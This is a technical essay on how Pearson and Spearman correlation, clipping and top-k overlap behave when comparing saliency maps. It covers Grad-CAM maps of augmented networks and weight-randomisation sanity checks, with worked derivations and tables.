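Grad-CAM maps lay between the two groups. When a 14 × 14 map is enlarged to fit a 224 × 224 image, each high-valued cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels, so its values can still be extreme but are not confined to a single pixel.

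Some newer methods make the extreme values more extreme. IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients, weights each pixel by its squared gradient at every step of the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that this concentrates the scores in a few isolated, extremely large values. The paper's tests produced a contrast much like the one between Spearman and Pearson. One test reveals pixels from the highest score down and records the network's confidence, so only the order of the pixels matters. On ResNet101, IDGI scored 0.49 and integrated gradients 0.40. Another test rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a series of thresholds and measures their overlap with the object. On this test, IDGI scored 0.02 and integrated gradients 0.08, and IDGI came last on all six networks.

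Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI's spikes are gradient noise. The overlap test is weak evidence for that, because a handful of pixels covers little of a large object even if they all lie on it. How concentrated a map is and how its high pixels are arranged are separate properties. *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, reports concentration as the share of cells that holds half the total score, and arrangement as the share of selected cells that touch another selected cell. Neither Pearson nor Spearman correlation depends on whether the high pixels touch.

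### Clipping at a high percentile

The clipping described earlier stops a few extreme pixels from taking up most of a picture's colour scale. Without it, a pixel 224 standard deviations high would leave less than 4% of the scale for all the others. Smilkov and colleagues therefore lower every score above the 99th percentile to that percentile, and warn that maps may otherwise come out almost entirely black. Some researchers also clip before measuring. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) caps scores at the 99.9th percentile so that outliers don't dominate the pictures or the evaluations.

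Clipping at the 99th percentile changes Pearson a great deal in the constructed examples. Suppose the scores other than the spike in a 224 × 224 map are normally distributed, so that the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Clipping both maps raises $r$ from 0.71 to 0.9999 when they are identical except for the spike, and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.0001 when they are unrelated except for a shared spike. Spearman hardly changes in either case, because the clipped pixel stays at the top of the ranking, tied only with the rest of the top 1%.

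Pearson on clipped scores is close to the Winsorized correlation, which pulls in both tails and which de Winter and colleagues list among the robust alternatives. Clipping limits how much one pixel can add to the sum that Pearson averages. The limit is about 5.5 for normal scores and about 24 for the lognormal map with $s=1$, compared with 3 for Spearman, so clipped Pearson still gives hot pixels more weight than Spearman does.

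Clipping works less well on coarse maps. In a 49-cell map, the usual interpolation puts the 99th percentile about halfway between the two highest scores. Clipping there lowers a spike of 7 standard deviations only to about 4.7. If we clip just that map, $r$ rises from 0.71 to roughly 0.83. If we enlarge the map first, clipping may do nothing, because one hot cell fills 2% of the pixels and the 99th percentile falls inside it.

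### When the extreme pixel is the explanation

Spearman correlation and clipping both reduce the effect of an extreme pixel's magnitude, which is appropriate only if that magnitude is noise. Smilkov and colleagues did not settle whether scattered high-valued pixels reflect how the network decides, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes this as uncertain.

There is good evidence that much of the scatter is noise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) trained a network on images that each had a patch of random pixels in the corner. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the gradient there was not zero. This shows that a gradient map can mark pixels that are useless for the task, but not that the network ignores them, since a nonzero gradient means that a small change there would alter the score. Muzellec and colleagues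 tested whether the network ignores such variation more directly, by using the gradient to predict the network's output on slightly altered images. Removing the gradient's fine-scale variation barely increased the prediction error, so most of that variation seems to matter little even for the network's local behaviour.

A single pixel can nevertheless decide a network's output. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, altered one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, using the same position and colour throughout each class. When they moved each alteration onto a different picture, the network trained on the altered images chose the class matched to that pixel 72% of the time. A network trained on unaltered images did so 10% of the time, which is chance level.

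A faithful saliency map of the altered network should have a spike at that pixel. Suppose the maps of two such networks share a spike 96 standard deviations high but are otherwise unrelated. Pearson is 0.90, but Spearman is only 0.003 even though both networks rely on the same pixel. If only one network has learned the shortcut and the maps are otherwise identical, Pearson is 0.32 and Spearman is 0.999. Spearman is misleading in both cases, and clipping would make Pearson misleading too.

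The pixels around a spike can hint at whether it is noise or marks a pixel that affects the network's output. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) found that when changing one pixel makes a network misclassify an image, nearby pixels tend to share the vulnerability. A high pixel among low neighbours is therefore more suspect than one in a raised patch. A stronger check is to average the maps from noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. A spike that appears in only one of 50 maps shrinks to a fiftieth of its height, while one that appears in all of them keeps its height. The most direct check is to change the pixel and see whether the network's output changes.

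## Grad-CAM maps of networks trained with different image augmentations

Published studies usually report correlations without the maps, so readers have to use the study's design and other results to work out why Pearson and Spearman correlations differ. In *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) examined whether data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, changes which parts of an image a network relies on. They found Pearson correlations that were on average lower than the Spearman correlations for the same maps.

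### The experiment

The baseline was a single EfficientNet-B0 image classifier trained on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. For each of seven augmentations, three networks with different random seeds were trained on the same 45,000 pictures plus one altered copy of each. The augmentations were affine transformations (rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing), cutmix (pasting in a piece of another picture), colour jitter, histogram equalisation, elastic distortion, random cropping and Gaussian blur. All 22 networks started from the same weights and trained for 30 passes through their data. Every augmentation improved accuracy over the baseline, and affine transformations improved it most.

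For each of 10,000 test images, they compared the Grad-CAM map of every augmented network with the baseline's map. They used Pearson and Spearman correlation, the mean absolute difference, the mean squared difference and top-k overlap. Top-k overlap is the number of pixels in the top k per cent of both maps, divided by the number in the top k per cent of at least one. They averaged each measure over the three seeds and drew box plots of the 10,000 averages for each augmentation.

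The median Pearson and Spearman correlations were both below 0.5 for all seven augmentations. Many images had values above 0.5, and a substantial number had negative ones. Overlap fell as k decreased from 20 to 10 to 5. The box plots looked much the same for every augmentation, so they gave little basis for distinguishing the augmentations' effects.

### The evidence for the authors' inference

Dorneles and colleagues infer from the lower Pearson values that the maps are "more alike in monotonicity than in terms of linear relationship". They cite the box plots and a set of "correlation maps", but only the box plots are relevant to this claim.

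A correlation map here is a table with one cell for each pair of augmentations. The cell for cutmix and blur contains the correlation between the 10,000 Pearson values for cutmix and the 10,000 for blur. A high value means that cutmix and blur networks tend to resemble the baseline most on the same images. The tables had lower values for Pearson than for Spearman, but we can't infer from this which coefficient is larger on a given pair of saliency maps, because the two tables would be identical even if Pearson were exactly 0.2 below Spearman on every image.

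The tables are also hard to use for their main purpose, grouping augmentations by their effects. The authors suggest that cutmix, affine transformations and colour jitter form one group, and blur and elastic distortion another. But the cells differ little, ranging only from 0.58 to 0.67 for the mean absolute difference. All the comparisons also share one baseline, so an unusual baseline map for an image would lower the scores of all seven augmentations together and raise every cell.

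The box plots show that Spearman correlation is higher than Pearson on average. If the scores were jointly normal, Spearman would instead be slightly lower for positively correlated maps. The gap could come from a difference in contrast, a few extreme pixels, or agreement about the parts of the image that neither network uses much.

### A shared background

Suppose two maps have the same hot region, which covers a fraction $f$ of the pixels, but their scores inside it are unrelated. The pixels outside it have very low scores and the same rank order in both maps.

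Only the hot pixels contribute to Spearman's sum of squared rank differences. If there are $m=fn$ of them, in random order, the sum is $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}\approx 1-f^3 .$$

With a hot region covering a fifth of the image, $\rho=0.99$.

For Pearson, treat the background as flat at zero and let the hot scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $v\mu$. The average product of the two maps' scores is $f\mu^2$ and the product of their means is $f^2\mu^2$, so the covariance is $f(1-f)\mu^2$. Each variance is $f(1-f)\mu^2+fv^2\mu^2$. Dividing gives

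$$r=\frac{1-f}{1-f+v^2} .$$

If the hot scores follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, then $v=1$ and $r=(1-f)/(2-f)$, or 0.44 for $f=0.2$. The gap between the Spearman and Pearson correlations is then 0.55. The order of the most important pixels differs completely between the two maps, but under Dorneles and colleagues' interpretation, the gap would mean that the maps order their pixels almost identically and differ only in how the scores are spaced.

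Changing the order of the background values affects only the Spearman correlation. If that order is random too, $\rho$ falls to $3f(1-f)=0.48$, while the Pearson correlation $r$ stays at 0.44 because the background is flat.

The hot regions need not coincide either. Let each map have its own hot fifth, placed at random, and let the pixels that are not hot keep a common order. Pearson is then zero. A pixel stays in the background of both maps with probability $(1-f)^2$, and working through the rank covariance gives

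$$\rho=(1-f)^4=0.41 .$$

| Hot fifth | Order of the background | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pixels, unrelated scores | Identical | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Same pixels, unrelated scores | Unrelated | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated pixels | Identical | 0.41 | 0 |
| Unrelated pixels | Unrelated | 0 | 0 |

Both medians are below 0.5, so the typical gap in the study is presumably much smaller than 0.55, but even weak agreement in the background is enough to produce a small gap. If the ranks of the background pixels correlate at $c$ instead of 1, the Spearman correlation for unrelated hot regions is $0.41c$, so a gap of 0.1 needs a $c$ of only about 0.24.

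That much agreement seems plausible for Grad-CAM. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes its maps as smooth and spatially coherent, reflecting the object's location more than the precise order of individual pixels. In a smooth map, scores tend to fall with distance from the highest-scoring region. Objects in photographs are often near the middle, so two networks may both rank the corners lowest even if they rely on different parts of the object. Dorneles and colleagues did not measure the background separately, so this alternative explanation for the agreement has not been established.

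### What tied zeros change

Standard Grad-CAM sets negative totals to exactly zero. If every background pixel is zero in both maps, the background pixels have no order because their scores are all equal.

If the hot regions coincide, this barely matters. The background pixels all share one average rank, the hot pixels rank above them, and Spearman becomes

$$\rho=\frac{1-f}{1-f+f^2/3} ,$$

which is 0.98 for $f=0.2$. Spearman stays high because the ranks still separate the hot region from the rest, and that separation accounts for nearly all of the rank variance. The formula is Pearson's with $f^2/3$ in place of $v^2$. Pearson is therefore lower when the hot scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and higher when they vary by less than $f/\sqrt3$ of it.

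If the hot regions are unrelated, the zeros leave no common order between the maps, and Spearman drops from 0.41 to zero, the same as Pearson. If only one map has zeros and the hot regions coincide, Spearman is 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.70 for a map that is four fifths zeros.

How well the shared-background explanation fits the augmentation study therefore depends on how many zeros the study's maps contain and whether those zeros fall on the same pixels. A histogram of the scores would help settle this, as would recomputing Spearman without the pixels that are zero in both maps.

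### When the background supplies the whole correlation

A version of this problem occurs in fluorescence microscopy, where biologists correlate the brightness of two dyes to see whether two molecules occur together. Adler and Parmryd (2014), in *Quantifying Colocalization*, simulated pairs of images by placing objects of random brightness at random positions. The brightnesses were uncorrelated in pixels that contained both dyes, but including the empty pixels made the Pearson correlation positive. Adler and Parmryd recommend measuring correlation only where both dyes are present and reporting separately how much the dyes overlap.

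The clearest real example comes from automated microscopy. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to choose what to measure on a material's surface. From a first scan, the system produces a map of scientific interest and a validity map, which scores how reliable a measurement would be at each pixel. The researchers ran this analysis four times on one scan of a ceramic and correlated the maps from each of the six pairs of runs. The correlations are calculated the same way as for saliency maps, although these maps rate places for the next measurement and do not explain a network's output.

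| Pixels included | Validity map | Interest score alone | Interest score after applying validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Validity above 0.8 in all four runs | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Validity above 0.5 in all four runs | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Below a band of scan artefacts | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

All four runs marked a band at the top of the scan as unusable. Slautin and colleagues attribute the high full-image values to this shared exclusion, and conclude that the runs avoid the same regions but rank the remaining pixels differently.

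The interest scores are the stronger evidence for this. Their average correlation across runs rose from 0.02 to 0.73 when the system combined them with the validity maps. The band takes up about a quarter of the rows, so $f$ is about 0.75 in the formula for a shared background. Unrelated scores inside the band then reach $r=0.73$ if their standard deviation is about 30% of their mean.

The fall in the validity map's correlation is harder to interpret. If all four runs scored a pixel above 0.8, its scores can only range from 0.8 to 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range can be low even when the scores are nearly equal. The 0.96 figure is arguably the relevant one for deciding where not to measure. A third kind of map, which marked the boundaries between differently polarised areas, had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.42 whichever pixels the authors included, so its agreement did not come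 from the band.

The authors computed only Pearson. For the idealised case with a quarter of the image at zero, Spearman would be 0.57 and Pearson 0.73. Spearman is higher when the hot region is small and its scores vary widely, and Pearson is higher when the region is large and its scores are fairly even. Knowing which coefficient is higher therefore doesn't show whether a shared background is inflating the agreement.

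### Overlap and its chance level

Top-k overlap seems to avoid the influence of the background, since it considers only the highest-scoring pixels. Dorneles and colleagues found less overlap in the top 5% of pixels than in the top 20%, and they take this as confirmation that augmented networks and the baseline differ in the regions they rely on most.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. If two maps each select a share $f$ of the pixels at random, they have $f^2$ in common and $2f-f^2$ between them, so the expected overlap in a large map is

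$$\frac{f^2}{2f-f^2}=\frac{f}{2-f} .$$

This is 0.11 for the top 20%, 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.03 for the top 5%.

Subtracting the overlap expected by chance isn't enough, because overlap also falls when two maps agree equally well at every level. For jointly normal scores with $r=0.5$, the relation is the same throughout the range, but the overlap falls from 0.28 to 0.19 to 0.14. As a multiple of chance, it rises from 2.5 to 5.4. A falling overlap is therefore evidence of special disagreement at the top only if it falls faster than this.

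Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, retrained each one ten times, and compared the Grad-CAM maps of every pair of retrained versions. The average correlation was 0.85 for EfficientNetB3, a larger network from the same family as the one in the augmentation study.

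| Pixels selected | Observed overlap | Normal scores with $r=0.85$ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Top 15% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Top 5% | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The observed overlap falls by 0.15, and the normal model predicts a fall of 0.17. These maps seem to agree on their highest pixels about as well as expected for a correlation of 0.85. The match is only rough because the observed values are averages over images whose correlations varied widely. Dorneles and colleagues give their overlaps only in box plots, without such a reference line, so their conclusion about the most important pixels is stronger than a falling overlap can support.

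They select every pixel at or above the score at the chosen percentile, and note that ties can make the selection larger than intended. If more than 80% of a Grad-CAM map is zero, the threshold for the top 20% is zero and the selection covers the whole image. Two such maps would have an overlap of 1 even if their hot regions were different. The threshold for the top 5% would usually still be positive, so in sparse maps ties alone could make the overlap lower at 5% than at 20%.

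### Negative correlations and small differences

The authors take a negative correlation to mean that where one network's scores rise, the other's fall. It can also mean simply that the hot regions are in different places. If two maps are flat except for raised areas that each cover a share $f$ of the image and do not touch, then

$$r=-\frac{f}{1-f} ,$$

or −0.25 for areas of a fifth. Adler and Parmryd make the same distinction for dyes, and argue that when two dyes are in different places it is better to report the lack of overlap and leave out the negative correlation.

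The mean absolute and squared differences have the opposite weakness, since they can make unrelated maps look similar. If two maps each score 1 on a tenth of their pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the two tenths don't overlap, the maps have no important pixel in common. Yet their mean absolute and mean squared differences are both only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, because both maps are 0 on the other 80% of pixels. Dorneles and colleagues use these two measures to conclude that the maps do not generally differ by much.

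### Forty-nine values instead of 50,176

For an image of 50,176 pixels, the last convolutional layer of EfficientNet-B0 has only 7 × 7 cells. Interpolation enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image but adds no information.

To see what this does to significance tests, write Pearson as the average of products of standardised scores. For two unrelated maps, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j c^A_{ij}\,c^B_{ij} ,$$

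where $c^A_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores at pixels $i$ and $j$ in map $A$, and $c^B_{ij}$ is the same for map $B$. If all pixels are independent, only the $n$ terms with $i=j$ remain and the variance is $1/n$. If each cell fills a block of 32 × 32 identical pixels, every pixel has 1,024 terms equal to 1, counting its own, and the variance is $1{,}024/50{,}176=1/49$. The effective number of pixels is the number of cells.

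A correlation of 0.10 is 22 standard deviations from zero if we treat the 50,176 pixels as independent samples, but only 0.7 if we treat the cells as the independent samples. Software that uses the pixel count will therefore report a very small p-value even for two unrelated maps.

The 49 cells in each map amount to fewer than 49 independent values, because neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image. If the correlation between cells in both maps halves with each step across the grid, the effective number of independent values is a little over 20. Correlations between unrelated maps would then have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a moderately negative value for one image may be due to chance.

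The maps may not have been this coarse. The study's background section describes enlarging them by pointwise multiplication with guided backpropagation, which would add pixel-level detail, but the experimental section specifies the default Grad-CAM algorithm, which only interpolates. If the study used the multiplication, the maps would have more than 49 independent values and probably more extreme ones, which would make isolated high pixels a likelier cause of the low Pearson values.

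Averaging over images removes most of this uncertainty. If the images are independent, chance correlations with a standard deviation of 0.2 average to within about 0.002 of zero over 10,000 images. So the average gap in the box plots is very unlikely to come from having too few cells, even though the values for a single image are unreliable.

The same averaging would make it possible to test the shared-background explanation by computing Pearson only within the top fifth of the baseline's map. Restricting the range lowers the correlation even when agreement is uniform; for normal scores, an overall $r$ of 0.50 becomes 0.26. If the agreement came only from a shared background, the correlation within the top fifth would be about zero. One map would supply only about ten cells, too few to distinguish these two predictions, but thousands of images would make them easy to tell apart.

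### Would the maps differ without augmentation?

The correlations could also be lower because each map explains the class that its own network predicted. When two networks disagree, one map may show the evidence for "cat" and the other the evidence for "dog". Dorneles and colleagues separated the images that both networks classified correctly, where the predicted class must be the same, from those that one or both got wrong. This changed the distributions very little for any measure, so different classes don't seem to explain much of the disagreement between the maps.

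The lack of a retrained baseline is more serious. Retraining a network, even on the same data, changes its maps. For medical scans, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) measured repeatability with Spearman correlation and found considerable differences between the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) compared networks that differed only in settings such as the random seed and the shuffling of a set of chest X-rays. They found that the networks' explanations had an average consistency of about 33%.

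Starting every network from the same weights, as Dorneles and colleagues did, removes only part of this variation. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained many copies of the classifier ResNet18 and divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the variation around it. The ratio was 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.83 when they were fixed, so the variation was larger than the average map in both cases. If two maps share a signal and have independent noise, a ratio of $s$ implies a correlation of roughly $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.33 for varying weights and 0.41 for fixed ones. They also found that Grad-CAM maps from the top layer vary less than these plain gradient maps, but still enough to change which broad area a map highlights.

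Re Depaolini and Hasson's retrained networks give a more direct idea of how much Grad-CAM maps vary. For four of their six architectures, the average correlation between retrained versions was 0.99, but it was 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. They retrained only the last few layers of each network. Dorneles and colleagues trained on different data and let the networks diverge throughout training, so their maps could well differ more than this for reasons unrelated to augmentation.

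Summary measures can be more stable than the maps they summarise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), which scores regions of Grad-CAM maps instead of single pixels, found that the correlations between its models' region scores were stable across training seeds. But it trained every model, including its baseline, with several seeds, whereas the augmentation study has only one baseline network. The augmented networks also trained on twice as many images per pass, so they took about 84,000 training steps instead of 42,000. A suitable control would be to train networks without augmentation, using new seeds and the larger number of steps. If their maps differed from the baseline's as much as the augmented networks' maps do, and with the same gap between Pearson and Spearman, augmentation would not be needed to explain either result.

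## Saliency maps before and after a network's weights are randomised

If we replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, its saliency maps should change. Adebayo and colleagues turned this expectation into a test, and much of the use of Spearman correlation on saliency maps goes back to it. They randomise the output layer, compute a new map for the same image and correlate it with the original. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. If a method's map hardly changes during this process, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.

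Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same after randomisation on every network and dataset tested. For one network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps before and after full randomisation were virtually indistinguishable.

For integrated gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient, Spearman correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

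### Signed and absolute scores

Taking absolute values is not a monotone transformation, so it can hide a change in the order of the signed scores. In the following example, the scores of four of the eight pixels change sign after randomisation, but all eight scores keep the same magnitude.

| Pixel | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
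| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | −6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | −7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The absolute values are identical, so both coefficients are 1 on them. On the signed scores, the squared rank differences sum to 84, which gives

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 84}{8\times 63}=0 .$$

Pearson is also 0, because the products of the two scores sum to zero and the second map has a mean of zero.

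More generally, suppose a large map's scores are symmetric around zero and a random share $q$ of them change sign. Both signed coefficients are then $1-2q$, because each rank, measured from the middle of the ranking, changes sign with its score. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1/2, both coefficients therefore fall from 1 to 0 and remain equal.

Whether to keep the signs depends on what they mean. In integrated gradients, a positive score counts towards the class and a negative one against it, so a map loses much of its content if its signs are scrambled, even if the magnitudes stay the same. A picture of the absolute values would not show this loss. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of a bird in such pictures after randomising several blocks of layers.

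### Pixels that are zero in both maps

The signed results came after a dispute. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that for integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels whose scores are zero whatever the network's weights are.

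Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is black, so any two networks' maps share those zeros. The earlier formula for a shared background of zeros, $(1-f)/(1-f+f^2/3)$, gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98 when the remaining fifth of the scores are positive and unrelated. With half the pixels at zero, it gives 0.86. Sundararajan and Taly simulated that case and found a value above 0.8.

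Shared zeros raise the correlation only because taking absolute values moves them to the bottom of the ranking. If a signed map has as many positive scores as negative ones, its zeros are in the middle of the ranking, so they have the mean rank and add nothing to the covariance. The table shows both coefficients for a digit that has equally bright strokes and covers a fifth of the image, assuming the two networks' gradients are independent and normally distributed.

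| Scores compared | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Absolute, stroke pixels only | 0 | 0 |
| Signed, all pixels | 0 | 0 |

The strokes in real digits vary in brightness, which leaves some agreement between the maps even among the nonzero pixels. Sundararajan and Taly found that the absolute Spearman correlation on those pixels dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They got almost the same value, 0.424, by multiplying each image by two unrelated random vectors and correlating the results. Both maps contain the same brightness factor, so bright pixels tend to score high in both.

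What counts as a low correlation depends on how the saliency maps are made and compared. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing real maps with random noise, and found average Spearman correlations within 0.001 of zero. Zero is a suitable reference for plain gradients, but for absolute integrated gradients on the nonzero pixels of MNIST, the expected correlation is about 0.42 when the network has lost everything it learned.

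### The Hindered Transformer

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) reports both coefficients for the same test. Its image classifier, the Hindered Transformer, keeps the patches of an image separate, so its score for a class is a sum of contributions from individual patches, and these contributions form the saliency map. Randomising the final classification layer brought both coefficients below 0.5 and left Spearman lower than Pearson, the opposite of the Grad-CAM result in the augmentation study. Randomising further layers changed little.

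Jeanneret and colleagues call both measures "absolute" without defining the term. They say they follow Adebayo and colleagues, so they probably correlated the absolute values of the scores. But they could have taken the absolute value of each coefficient instead, which is a different measure.

On the first reading, a plausible explanation is that randomising the classification layer leaves the layers below it intact. Those layers produce a vector for each patch, which the classification layer multiplies by a set of weights to get a score. A long vector tends to give a large score, positive or negative, under almost any weights. The two maps would then have large scores in the same places but little else in common.

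To see what this does to the coefficients, suppose a share $f$ of the patches have vectors $K$ times as long as the rest, and each score is the vector's length times an independent normal variable. If $L$ is the length of a randomly chosen patch's vector, the Pearson correlation of the absolute scores is

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\frac{\pi}{2}E[L^2]-E[L]^2} .$$

For Spearman, a patch with a long vector has a larger absolute score than one with a short vector with probability $p=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan K$, and

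$$\rho=12f(1-f)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

When a tenth of the patches have vectors five times as long as the rest, $r=0.43$ and $\rho=0.15$. Both are below 0.5 and Pearson is higher, as in the study. Spearman is low because nine tenths of the patches have short vectors, and these are ranked in random order.

This is an inference, since Jeanneret and colleagues do not report the lengths of the patch vectors. The results in *DifFRACT* are partly similar. The gap was larger in the text stream, where noise determined the order of the weaker influences, and the attribution scores there were also slightly more unequal (a Gini coefficient of 0.52 against 0.49, where 0 means all values are equal). The paper does not establish whether the inequality caused the wider scatter.

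On the second reading, Pearson could be higher by chance alone. Coefficients for unrelated maps scatter around zero, so their absolute values have a positive average. Pearson coefficients scatter more widely when a few patches dominate. In the same example on a 7 × 7 grid, the average absolute coefficient would be roughly 0.25 for Pearson and 0.12 for Spearman, even though the signed maps are unrelated. Reporting the average signed coefficient over images would remove this ambiguity, because in this simple model the signed coefficients average zero.

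### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that an explanation method can do well on the test by being noisy. They argue that if the covariance of the ranks cannot be negative, the lowest possible Spearman correlation is zero, which a map of random noise reaches. They prove similar results for mean squared error and for SSIM, an image similarity index that combines means, variances and covariances over small patches. The argument about Spearman also applies to Pearson, so replacing one with the other does not fix the problem.

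They add that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the scores is. The earlier six-pixel pair, with a Pearson correlation of 0.997 and a Spearman correlation of −0.14, is a counterexample, but the theorem does not depend on this claim.

The theorem is simple, and its practical importance comes from methods that mix noise with signal. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of each map's variance is signal, the rest is independent noise, and the signals before and after randomisation correlate at $c$. Then

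$$r=\lambda c .$$

If a noise-free method's signal correlates at $c=0.6$ before and after randomisation, its maps have a Pearson correlation of 0.6. A noisy method with $c=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.3$ has a correlation of $c\lambda=0.27$. The lower value makes the second method look better, although its signal depends less on the learned weights. For normally distributed scores, the Spearman correlations are 0.58 and 0.26, which put the methods in the same order.

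Binder and colleagues found that another test ranks saliency methods differently from the randomisation test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both in the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network, also beat them. Blurring produces unnatural images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so this test is imperfect too, but it does measure something about the trained network.

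Binder and colleagues also argue that even a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the layers above them, so its score should be low in the maps from before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder's team randomised single layers of one such network, its class scores still correlated with the original ones.

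Large activations also tend to stay influential. Take two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron, with every value in one group at least $K$ times every value in the other. If the weights are random and normal and the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's total exceeds it with probability at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan K ,$$

which is 6% for $K=5$. The proposed explanation for the Hindered Transformer relies on much the same effect.

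Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. They recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In the version published the following year, they also warn that anyone who tunes an explanation method on this score may select a noisier one.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements. The first averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Similarity, measured with SSIM, then rose strongly for gradient-based methods but barely changed for guided backpropagation. This is what we would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods. However, the largest difference between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one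 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The second test uses no correlation at all. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} ,$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the new one. Under this test guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the original order. A map of pure noise generally ranked lower than in the original test, but not always last.

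Unlike correlation, the entropy test doesn't account for where scores occur in the image, because it uses only their histogram. If randomisation moved every hot spot to a different part of the image but left the set of scores unchanged, the test would give a result of zero, while the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two maps would both fall below 1.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three tests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for results that stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, at least one of the new tests scored higher than the original, though in one case by only 0.001. No test scored above 0.74. The explanations from every method they tried changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues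 recommend.

The original test remains in use alongside these revisions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses Spearman correlation and randomises layers from each end of the network. In both cases, its maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the results, a problem that changing the correlation coefficient would not fix.

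### When the coefficient changes the verdict

Researchers have no agreed cut-off for passing. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.278 after full randomisation, with a spread of 0.059, and treats it as low. That seems reasonable, but the masks from the trained and random networks probably still have something in common. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and found a signed Spearman correlation of 0.416 for plain saliency maps and about 1.00 for the SplitLRP method. SplitLRP would fail at any plausible cut-off, since Pearson and Spearman are both 1 when a map doesn't change at all.

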